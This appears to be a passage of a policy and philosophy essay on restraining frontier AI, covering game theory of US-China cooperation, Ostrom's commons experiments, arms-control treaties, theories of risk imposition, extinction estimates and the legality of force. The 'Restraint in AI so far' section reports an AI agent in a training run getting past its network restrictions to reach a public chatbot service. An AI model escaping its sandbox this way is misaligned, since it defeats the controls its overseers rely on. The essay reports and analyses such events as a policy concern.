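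Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In this model, they are right if both governments think the danger is high enough and each has some confidence in the other. They are also right if both care about the future and neither can win outright. Their companion argument that outsiders can verify limits on AI matters because inspection is the most obvious way for each government to gain confidence in the other.

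### What the model leaves out

All these numbers are invented, and some conclusions depend on them. A government that thought a disaster would kill everyone would be unlikely to value it at only −15. If it chose −1,000, it would no longer benefit from racing while its rival held back once q exceeded about 0.2 per cent. The assurance problem would remain, because a side that expected its rival to race would still gain a little by racing too.

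That last result assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each project carried an independent 20 per cent chance of disaster, the combined chance would be 36 per cent. A side that joined the race would then expect −4.76 and a side that stayed out would expect −3, so each side should hold back even if its rival did not. Treating the risks as independent is probably too hopeful, because both projects might share the same flaw, or the first might finish before the second made any difference. But people who say they must race because others will are assuming their own project adds little to the danger, and they seldom defend that assumption.

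The model also has only two players, who are equal, see each other's choices and never make mistakes. Real governments misread evidence, and if each side responds to one breach by racing for ever, a single false alarm would end the truce. Governments are also seldom equal, and Beitz thought a stronger party could bear the risk of going first. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two powers are in capability, since cooperation could bring both to powerful AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. The two views are compatible, because a narrow lead gives a government more reason to want a truce but makes it riskier to go first.

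Finally, a government is made up of many people, and a president who leaves office in two years may put much less weight on the future than the citizens who would live with the results. The same may be true of a company that must raise money next month.

### Experiments with and without a sword

The model predicts what people would do if they cared only about their payoffs and calculated correctly. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested what people actually do in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Their title is a reply to Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words. Some of their groups could only talk, some could only fine each other, and some could do both. Elinor Ostrom (2002) describes the design in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* and gives results that the three published in a 1994 book.

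Eight people received tokens in each round and could put them into a shared resource or a safe investment with a fixed return. The shared resource paid well until the group put in too much, as a fishery does until it is overfished. The group earned most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. In theory, self-interested players would put in 64 and earn only 39 per cent of the best possible yield. Everyone chose in private, and the experimenters enforced no agreements. In the groups with fines, a player could pay a fee to fine another player, identified only by number. The results below are for groups whose members received 25 tokens a round.

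| What the group could do | Percentage of best possible yield | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Fine only | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters introduced | 85 | 67 |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93 | 90 |

Hobbes was wrong that words are too weak to matter. A single discussion more than doubled what the groups earned, and groups that could talk before every round broke only 13 per cent of their agreements. Groups that could fine each other but not talk did worse than groups that could do neither, because people paid to fine heavy users and, apparently, anyone they suspected of having fined them. But Hobbes was right that enforcement helps people who have already made an agreement. The groups that chose their own fines did best and broke only 4 per cent of their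 agreements, although groups willing to vote for fines may have been more cooperative from the start.

Talk did more than convey information. In a related experiment by Moir, players learned which joint strategy would earn the group most, but this changed their behaviour for only one round. They apparently needed to hear one another promise. If the same is true of governments, a scientific panel that convinced each government separately that a race was dangerous would achieve less than the same panel followed by negotiations.

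Talk worked less well when people could do more damage. Groups that could talk before every round reached 99 per cent of the best yield when each person had 10 tokens, but 73 per cent when each had 25. Ostrom compares the 10-token groups to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and the 25-token groups to farmers using chainsaws. Players in a race to superintelligence would face far more temptation than either group.

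Later experiments have produced mixed results on how much fines add. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, again had people share a resource whose returns fell as they used it more. Fines did not increase cooperation, whether or not people could talk, but agreements that nobody enforced helped considerably.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach asked in 2006 whether people would choose to join a community that allowed punishment. They put 84 people into groups of twelve for thirty rounds. In each round, everyone chose between a community that allowed punishment and one that did not, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to give to their community's common fund. The experimenters multiplied each fund by 1.6 and shared it equally among that community's members. Where punishment was allowed, members could then spend one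 token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

At first only 37 per cent chose the community with punishment, and they earned less than the others. By the last round 93 per cent had chosen it. They gave 19 of their 20 tokens and earned about a fifth more than the few people in the other community, who gave 3. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. The results from five laboratories met every test the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 per cent ended up in the community with punishment, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more, although the results were still in the same direction.

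Most people came to accept coercion once they had seen it work, roughly as Hobbes expected, but they accepted it from each other, without a ruler. Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that this design did not offer people a central punisher, so it does not show whether they would prefer one.

### From small groups to states

The experimenters acted as a kind of enforcer in the laboratory. When one player fined another, the experimenters' software took the money, and the victim could neither refuse to pay nor tell whom to retaliate against. A government that imposes sanctions on a nuclear power has no such help. The sanctions may also cost it as much as they cost the target, whereas each token a player spent on punishment in the 2006 experiment cost the target three.

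The players in Ostrom's experiments could also learn from their mistakes without losing much. Punishment became worthwhile only after about five rounds, but they were playing for just $15 to $25. Rivals building a system that could kill everyone might not get a second chance. Even the players who could not see what each person had taken knew the group's result, so they could tell when somebody had broken an agreement. Governments may not know enough about one another's AI projects to tell even that.

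These experiments refute the general claim that people will never keep an agreement unless someone stronger makes them. They cannot show how often the United States and China would keep one, and are most useful for identifying the conditions in which agreements tend to last. Ostrom found similar conditions outside the laboratory, including reliable signs of the resource's state that are easy to get, a shared understanding of how the resource works, and people who care about its future. In a study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, her main example, those governed by farmers were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food than those run by the government. The farmers still lived under a state that could stop them from killing each other, so even this example is not a case of Hobbesian anarchy.

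AI only partly meets Ostrom's conditions. Inspectors can count large collections of chips fairly cheaply. But governments have no shared understanding of how dangerous the technology is, and in the model that disagreement is enough to start a race.

### Two treaties between states

Arms control shows how states behave when no power above them can punish a breach. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, with each side's inspectors watching the other. The only penalty for cheating was that the other side might start building again, as in the repeated game. Both sides also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so cheating would have gained them little.

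Inspections under that treaty ended in 2001, as its terms provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. The treaty had lasted about thirty years, and Hobbes considered leagues between states profitable for as long as they last.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the Soviet one, later said he had believed the Americans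 still had one.

If Alibek's colleagues believed the same, the convention failed at least partly for lack of assurance. Neither agreement had an enforcer, but the one that worked had inspectors. Two cases can't prove that inspection made the difference, especially since germs are easier to hide than missiles and secretly keeping them may have seemed more useful. But they suggest that governments should try inspection before concluding that they need a sovereign. The largest AI training runs are hard to hide, like missiles, because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Research into more efficient training methods is easier to hide, like germ weapons, because a few people can do it unobserved.

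### Restraint in AI so far

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own training. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested its defences, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that the upgrades the company had made after an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had proved insufficient. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes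 AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with the internet blocked.

A strict reading of the prisoner's dilemma would not predict these pauses, since OpenAI stopped without any promise from its rivals. But OpenAI lost little by stopping. Eleven days is a small part of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues thought American companies had over Chinese ones. OpenAI was also fixing a fault in its own controls, and it decided for itself when to start again. A company willing to pause on those terms may still refuse to stop competing.

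The heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint that same month. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warned that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The executives' calls fit an assurance problem, in which each company would stop if the others did. They fit a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because a company that planned to cheat would also want everyone else to slow down.

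The governments have not gone as far. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that "SI", the administration's term for superintelligence, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

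This understanding may well hold without an enforcer, because it requires little that either government would refuse to do alone. Few leaders want a machine to start a war without their approval. In the model's terms, a government would gain hardly anything by breaking the understanding alone. The understanding also leaves each country free to build whatever it likes, so it is weak evidence about whether a limit on development would hold, since a government might see a great advantage in cheating on such a limit. Its main value may be that the two sides are talking, given how much talk achieved in Ostrom's experiments. Unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have continued since 2019 without needing either president's backing, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

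A leading state can also try to convince its rivals that they would be safe if it won. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They fear that rivals might otherwise start a war to stop American development. A government could make it harder for itself to back out of a commitment, for example by making a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. It could also make an attack on its rivals difficult or impossible to carry out.

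Two problems make such promises hard to believe. First, a consequence that restrains a government today might not matter to it once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could pretend to be harmless until it had won. Second, aims change, since different people may take office and power may corrupt those already there. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so helped the United States. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they can do this only if they still have enough power.

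They are more hopeful about rivals who are uncertain. A rival government may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the Americans will get it, or that they would use it to destroy anyone. A signal then only has to make that government somewhat more confident, much as a side in the assurance problem may need only 29 per cent confidence. But this kind of restraint would not stop the race. In the model, it raises the trailing side's payoff from 0. If that payoff rose above 1, the trailing side would no longer gain by racing in reply, but the leader would still be building a system that might kill them both.

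### What would show that an enforcer is needed

Rivals race both when they would gain by cheating on a limit and when they merely lack assurance that others would keep it. This makes it too quick to infer, as many people do, that only coercion could stop the companies and governments now racing. A serious offer would help to distinguish these cases. If one government proposed a limit that each side could check, and the other agreed about the danger but refused the limit, or accepted it and then cheated, that would be good evidence that restraint needs a penalty. The case for an enforcer would look weak if both governments kept a demanding limit for several years while inspectors confirmed that either could have gained by breaking it.

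Even if rivals need a penalty to hold back, they might not need a common power to impose it, since they could penalize each other. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade in order to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI, because China will never accept one that leaves it permanently second. Such a threat could create the expected loss of more than 2 without an authority above the two countries. It would fail if carrying it out would hurt the United States so much that China did not believe the threat.

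The need for a common enforcer would be clearer if governments agreed that a breach had occurred and wanted it punished, but each left the burden to the others. A body with its own funds and powers could then punish the breach. The need would also be clearer if a secret project could win before governments could agree on a response, and the enforcer could act faster than they could. If the enforcer were no faster, it would be better to control the chips beforehand.

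A government that thinks the danger is small would race even if it completely trusted its rivals to hold back. A large enough penalty would stop it, but better evidence of the danger might too, and an observer could not tell from its decision to race which was needed.

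## Whether developers may be coerced over a risk that is disputed

Penalizing a developer that sincerely thinks the danger is small forces it to act on somebody else's estimate. People accept this for drunk driving, where a driver who feels fit to drive after four drinks still loses his licence. But the police can point to thousands of past accidents, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

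The usual starting point is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill also let society act against "a definite risk of damage" to other people, but he did not say how large the risk must be, and nearly everything anyone does carries some. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man making toast, which has perhaps a one in several billion chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. Exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, is called risk imposition, and it cannot always justify coercion.

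Waiting to see what happens would not settle the dispute either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a very heavy load. Whoever sent the load across without reinforcing the bridge was reckless, even if the bridge held.

The main theories of risk have different implications for the following hypothetical case. A company plans to build a superintelligence that has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Otherwise, it will speed up medicine enough to save 10 million lives a year for ten years. Suppose for now that everyone accepts these figures.

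### Counting expected harm

The simplest method multiplies the lives lost or saved in each outcome by its probability. By this measure, the project is expected to cause 80 million deaths and save 99 million lives, a net gain of 19 million, so anyone who stopped it would do more harm than good.

That sum compares building now with never building. Suppose instead that the company could wait a year and use the time to cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but that 10 million people would die because of the delay. Waiting would prevent 16 million expected deaths, so the same method would favour making the company wait.

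Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary ageing and disease. Counting only the interests of people already alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model the chance can be as high as 97 per cent, because survivors would live so much longer. He warns that this model ignores who gets the extra years and whether each is worth as much as the last. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

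Much depends on whose lives are counted. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Someone who counts them will nearly always favour delay, because they will consider even a small chance of extinction far worse than giving up ten years of faster medical progress.

Critics object to the expected-harm method itself. Most people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, because they take extra care to avoid large disasters. The Stanford entry points out that the method rules this preference out, since the second risk carries half as many expected deaths. Extinction is the largest possible disaster, so people who share that preference have reason to reject the company's calculation. The method also ignores how risk is distributed among people, so it favours giving one person a 90 per cent chance of death over giving a hundred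 people a 1 per cent chance each.

### Rights against risk

Smith imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. The man has harmed nobody, yet no amount of enjoyment could justify what he did, and the stranger or a bystander would have been justified in using even extreme force to stop him. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others.

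The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how slight a probability of harm would violate such a right. If any probability would, even making toast would violate it. If only a high one would, the player can avoid violating it by choosing at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The danger to the stranger is then only about one in 600,000, but the stranger still seems to have every right to stop the game. Similarly, a polluter can pour poison into a river instead of a neighbour's pond, so that each of a million people downstream faces only a one in a million chance of harm. The chance that at least one of them is harmed is still nearly two in three.

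David McCarthy answers that every risk infringes a right, but people may infringe rights for a good enough reason, as when someone who has suddenly fallen ill takes a stranger's medicine to save his life. Smith replies that rights would then count for very little, since wanting toast could be a good enough reason to infringe them.

Smith considers how normal it would be for the harm to follow, as well as how probable. If a toaster burned a house down, people would look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring, whereas if one of the 100,000 revolvers went off, no explanation would be needed beyond bad luck.

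The company's project gives each person about a 1 in 100 chance of death. That is thousands of times more than the one in 500,000 that Smith uses as an illustrative threshold, so the company infringes the rights of 8 billion people under any plausible version of the theory. McCarthy could still allow the project, because saving 100 million lives is a much better reason to impose a risk than making toast. Someone who thinks rights are harder to outweigh will say that nobody may play Russian roulette on strangers, even to pay for a hospital.

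Under Smith's test, it matters where the 1 per cent comes from. If it is the chance that several well-understood safeguards all fail, the project resembles the toaster. The project resembles the revolver if the figure is a guess about a system that nobody knows how to control, because a disaster would then need no special explanation.

### Fair exchanges of risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. In his view, a person may expose others to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed. For example, people accept some danger from other people's cars and in return may drive cars that endanger others.

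The company could not justify its project by granting everyone else the same liberty, because if a hundred companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. The company would have to offer something else in return, presumably the medicine. That exchange is unfair to a child in a village without a clinic, who faces the same chance of death as the company's shareholders but may never receive the medicine. Even if the technology were no safer, the company could improve its case by guaranteeing her treatment and giving her government a say in the project.

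### What people could reasonably reject

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one somebody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' complaints without adding them up. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or the outcomes themselves.

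Before the outcome, a healthy twenty-year-old with sixty years ahead of her loses about seven months of expected life to a 1 per cent chance of death. A cancer patient with a year left loses less than four days, and might gain decades from the medicine. His complaint against a ban is much stronger than hers against the project, so contractualists who look at prospects would tend to let the company proceed. Their verdict depends on picking out a person like him. The medicine saves one person in eighty, so if each of them gains twenty years, an average person gains only about three months. (Counting years instead of lives would also turn the expected-harm sum against the project.)

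If complaints are judged after the outcome and the company has killed everyone, the young woman has lost sixty years and her complaint is at least as strong as the patient's. But she will probably not be killed. If contractualists give her possible death its full weight, they also seem to forbid air travel, because somebody will eventually die in a crash. If they reduce its weight to 1 per cent, they are again comparing prospects. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. On that view, she has some complaint even if the project goes well, because she had to live under the risk.

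*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that contractualists who judge a useful but risky practice only by people's prospects beforehand cannot explain why its victims should receive compensation. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

Changing the case shows which facts matter under each theory. Doubling the lives saved would strengthen the company's case on expected harm, but would not persuade someone who thinks the roulette player is never permitted to pull the trigger. Giving the medicine away would matter most to Hansson. If the company waited until only a few people were seriously ill, contractualists who compare prospects would judge the case the same way, because one dying patient has as strong a complaint as a million do.

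### From wrongdoing to force

A person can be liable to force without being wicked. Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, imagines a careful driver whose well-kept car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks that if one of the two must die, it should be the driver, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. A developer who goes ahead after his own colleagues have warned of extinction has less excuse than this driver.

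But the force must still be proportionate to the danger and to the responsibility of the people it harms. A court order costs the company money, which is a fair burden if the company is endangering people. An airstrike also kills the night guard, who had no say in what the company built. One can therefore hold that a government may close a laboratory over a 1 per cent risk, but that nobody may bomb it.

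### How large the risk is

Nobody knows that the chance is 1 per cent. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10 per cent. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that he also said the company had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. The table compares his estimate with others, using figures from that report, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026), *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) and the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

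| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Reported September 2026 | 10–20% chance of extinction |
| Elon Musk | Reported September 2026 | About 20% chance of "doom" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported September 2026 | 99.99% chance of "doom" |
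| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Median 3% chance of extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Median 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 |
| AI systems in a forecasting project | 2026 | Under 5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The rows do not all describe the same event, since "doom" can mean anything from extinction to people losing control of society. Amodei's figure is not an estimate of extinction. The tournament took place in 2022, before most of the progress that now alarms people. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, though he and Hinton agree that any number is a wild guess.

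The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *We're all going to die?* (2026) that these numbers confuse risk with uncertainty. With a risk, such as a lottery, people know how often something happens. The danger from superintelligence is uncertain because humanity has never built one, so there are no past cases to count. Treating such a figure like lottery odds, he says, creates an "illusion of precision". He accepts that people may state a percentage as a measure of their own confidence. He also thinks the danger may be real, and worth discussing even at tiny odds because so much is at stake.

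Listeners easily miss the difference. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that when an expert gives a percentage, most people assume a reliable procedure produced it, as with a rain forecast or the odds of surviving an operation. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares AI with the first atomic test in 1945. Some physicists had feared the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, so they calculated the chance, found it extraordinarily small, and went ahead. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne stresses that nobody has done a comparable calculation for superintelligence. The lack of a calculation supports Gunitsky's point about the numbers, but it gives little reassurance that building superintelligence is safe.

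The 2024 essay argues that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Forecasters have no similar past events or tested theory to rely on, and their records on elections are little evidence of how well they can predict extinction. By the essay's calculation, a standard scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to reveal that a forecaster never puts any event below 1 per cent.

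This is a good argument against basing a law on someone's exact estimate of the risk. It is a weaker argument for leaving developers alone, because a developer who goes ahead also relies on a controversial belief, that the system will not kill anyone. If reasonable people can reject the alarming estimates, they can also reject that belief. If the developer is wrong, other people could die, which would limit their freedom more than any regulation does.

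The dispute over numbers also matters more to some theories than to others. In the invented case, the expected-harm calculation counts against the project once the chance of extinction exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The superforecasters' median is below that threshold and the AI experts' is above it, so someone who relies on expected harm needs to know which group is right. Someone who believes in rights against risk may not need to know, because even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is the risk a sleeper would face from a player choosing among forty-four revolvers with a single bullet among them.

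Governments often act before scientists are sure. The Stanford entry explains that scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists, which keeps errors out of textbooks. But an airline that suspects a serious engine fault delays the flight without waiting for proof. International treaties and European law contain a precautionary principle, which lets governments act on a scientifically reasonable suspicion of danger. The principle suits AI fairly well, but it does not settle how strict the restrictions should be, because a ban could also cause deaths by delaying medicine.

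In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is worried about extinction but still has some sympathy for strict standards of evidence in policy, because they let people with different starting opinions agree. These standards are also slow to produce agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause in 1896, roughly eighty years before scientists reached even a rough consensus.

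### Who should judge

In chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that when two parties dispute a calculation, they must accept the reason of some arbitrator or judge, or else come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Without a judge, as in Kant's state of nature, the least worried laboratory or government decides for everyone else whether the risk is acceptable. A public judge would at least replace the most optimistic private opinion with a common decision.

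Hobbes makes the obvious reply in the same chapter, where he says that an account is not correctly added up just because a great many people have approved it. A judge can end the quarrel about who decides and still get the answer wrong. In most disputes this hardly matters. Two neighbours, for example, can live with a boundary that is a metre out. But if a judge wrongly licensed a superintelligence, it could kill the judge and both parties.

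Hobbes's own theory makes the judge's authority weakest here. Hobbes holds that no one can give up the right to defend his own life, so a ruling that exposes people to death may not bind them. Each of them would again have to decide how much danger was too much, which is what Hobbes wanted a judge to prevent.

The rejoinder does not show that private judgement is better. Hobbes's rule that nobody should judge a case in which he stands to profit would disqualify a developer, who has money and reputation at stake. A public body can hear both sides, publish its reasons and reopen the case when new evidence appears. This gives people who disagree some reason other than fear to accept its decision, though it does not make its estimate true. A judge would also not need an agreed probability of extinction if AI developers had to show that their systems were safe enough. Drug regulators usually require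 companies to show this before selling a medicine, and do not wait for somebody to prove that it kills.

### Nobody agreed to the risk

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. The company in the invented case would be operating on 8 billion people without having asked most of them. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Hinton, Browne, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin,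 2026) gives the full text, which does not specify whose agreement would count as buy-in or how to measure it.

In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, which is a reason to treat its poll with caution. But a year later Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported on another study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

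Public support for restraining AI development depends heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Offered four options on the pace of development, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also had as its headline finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast.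 Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

These answers support regulation more clearly than a halt to all advanced AI, though many people may want to halt superintelligence in particular. They also come only from the United States, and Americans can't consent to a risk on behalf of Nigerians. Even within one country, a majority can't literally consent for the minority who said no.

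If consent had to be unanimous, one objector could stop the project. But the company, or a government sheltering it, could also object to the ban. A state outside the treaty can fairly say it never agreed to any limit, just as people abroad can say they never agreed to its experiment.

These complaints are not equally strong. People ordinarily need permission to endanger somebody else, but they don't need an attacker's permission to defend themselves. A government may accept dangers for its own citizens, if they have a real say, but not for anyone else's. The government's complaint is much stronger when the limit covers work that endangers nobody, as the MIRI draft's presumption about large training runs sometimes would. The cancer patient also has a good complaint. Someone who stops a doctor from reaching a patient does more than fail to help, so supporters of a ban need to give the cancer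 patient a better answer than that he never had a right to the medicine.

### Force against a state that has attacked no one

A government usually coerces a domestic company through licences, fines and court orders. Stopping a foreign government that refuses any limit might mean an act of war against a country that has attacked no one. Article XII of the MIRI draft would allow such an act.

Lawyers distinguish pre-emption, which meets an attack that is about to begin, from prevention, which removes a danger that may arise later. The classic test for pre-emption comes from a dispute over Britain's destruction in 1837 of the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Article 51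 of the UN Charter, adopted in 1945, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers read it as still allowing a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that reading in 2004, but said that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

Training a superintelligence is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The developer aims no weapon at anyone and endangers its own country's citizens along with everyone else. Supporters of early action can answer that Webster's test is meant to make states wait until their last chance to act, and that with superintelligence this chance may come before training ends. This argument has some force, but governments have made similar arguments for many preventive wars. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq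 largely over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

The Security Council has wider powers, since it may authorize force against a threat to the peace even if nobody has attacked. But the United States and China, which lead in AI and are the two states most likely to build a superintelligence, can each veto its decisions, including any decision to authorize force against them.

Even a lawful strike would have to be necessary. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes answering states outside a ban with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. The most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which relies on machines from a single Dutch company. Refusing to sell chips is much easier to justify than bombing, and bombing is unnecessary while export controls work. Miotti expects the leverage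 from chip supply to fade within years as hardware and training methods improve, which is a reason to impose controls early, before anyone can claim that a strike is the only option left.

A strike also has to be proportionate: the harm it does must not exceed the harm it prevents. Suppose that bombing the project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone has an even chance of ending it for good. The strike then prevents 40 million expected deaths, ignoring the lost medicine. If it also brings a 3 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, it causes 30 million expected deaths and is proportionate, but at 5 per cent it causes 50 million and is not. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is right, even a 2 per cent chance of such a war makes the strike disproportionate. Gunitsky's objection applies to the chance of war as well as to the chance of extinction, so a government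 could justify or condemn almost any strike by adjusting two figures that nobody can check.

Bombing may not end a project for good, either. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had begun operating, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi programme, argues that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb. A government whose data centre was bombed might likewise move its research somewhere harder to find. The bombing would also clearly be an armed attack, so Article 51 would entitle that government and its allies to fight back.

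## Whether the burdens of restraint would be fair

People who agree that the danger justifies limits on AI can still object to how those limits distribute the burdens. A government may complain that they rank it below other governments, or a company that they protect its rivals. A mathematician whose subject becomes illegal may object even if the ban applies equally to every other mathematician, because she has endangered nobody.

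### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the status to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members give up nuclear weapons but keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV. Under Article VI, every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

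India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". China had also denounced the treaty for years as a tool of the two superpowers, but because it had tested its first bomb in 1964, it was able to join in 1992 with the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state.

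The five recognized powers have kept only part of their promise. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but all five still have them, and China is building more. The other members had their best chance to insist on the rest in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and it came up for renewal. They made it permanent, partly because of a programme that included a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and it has never come into force.

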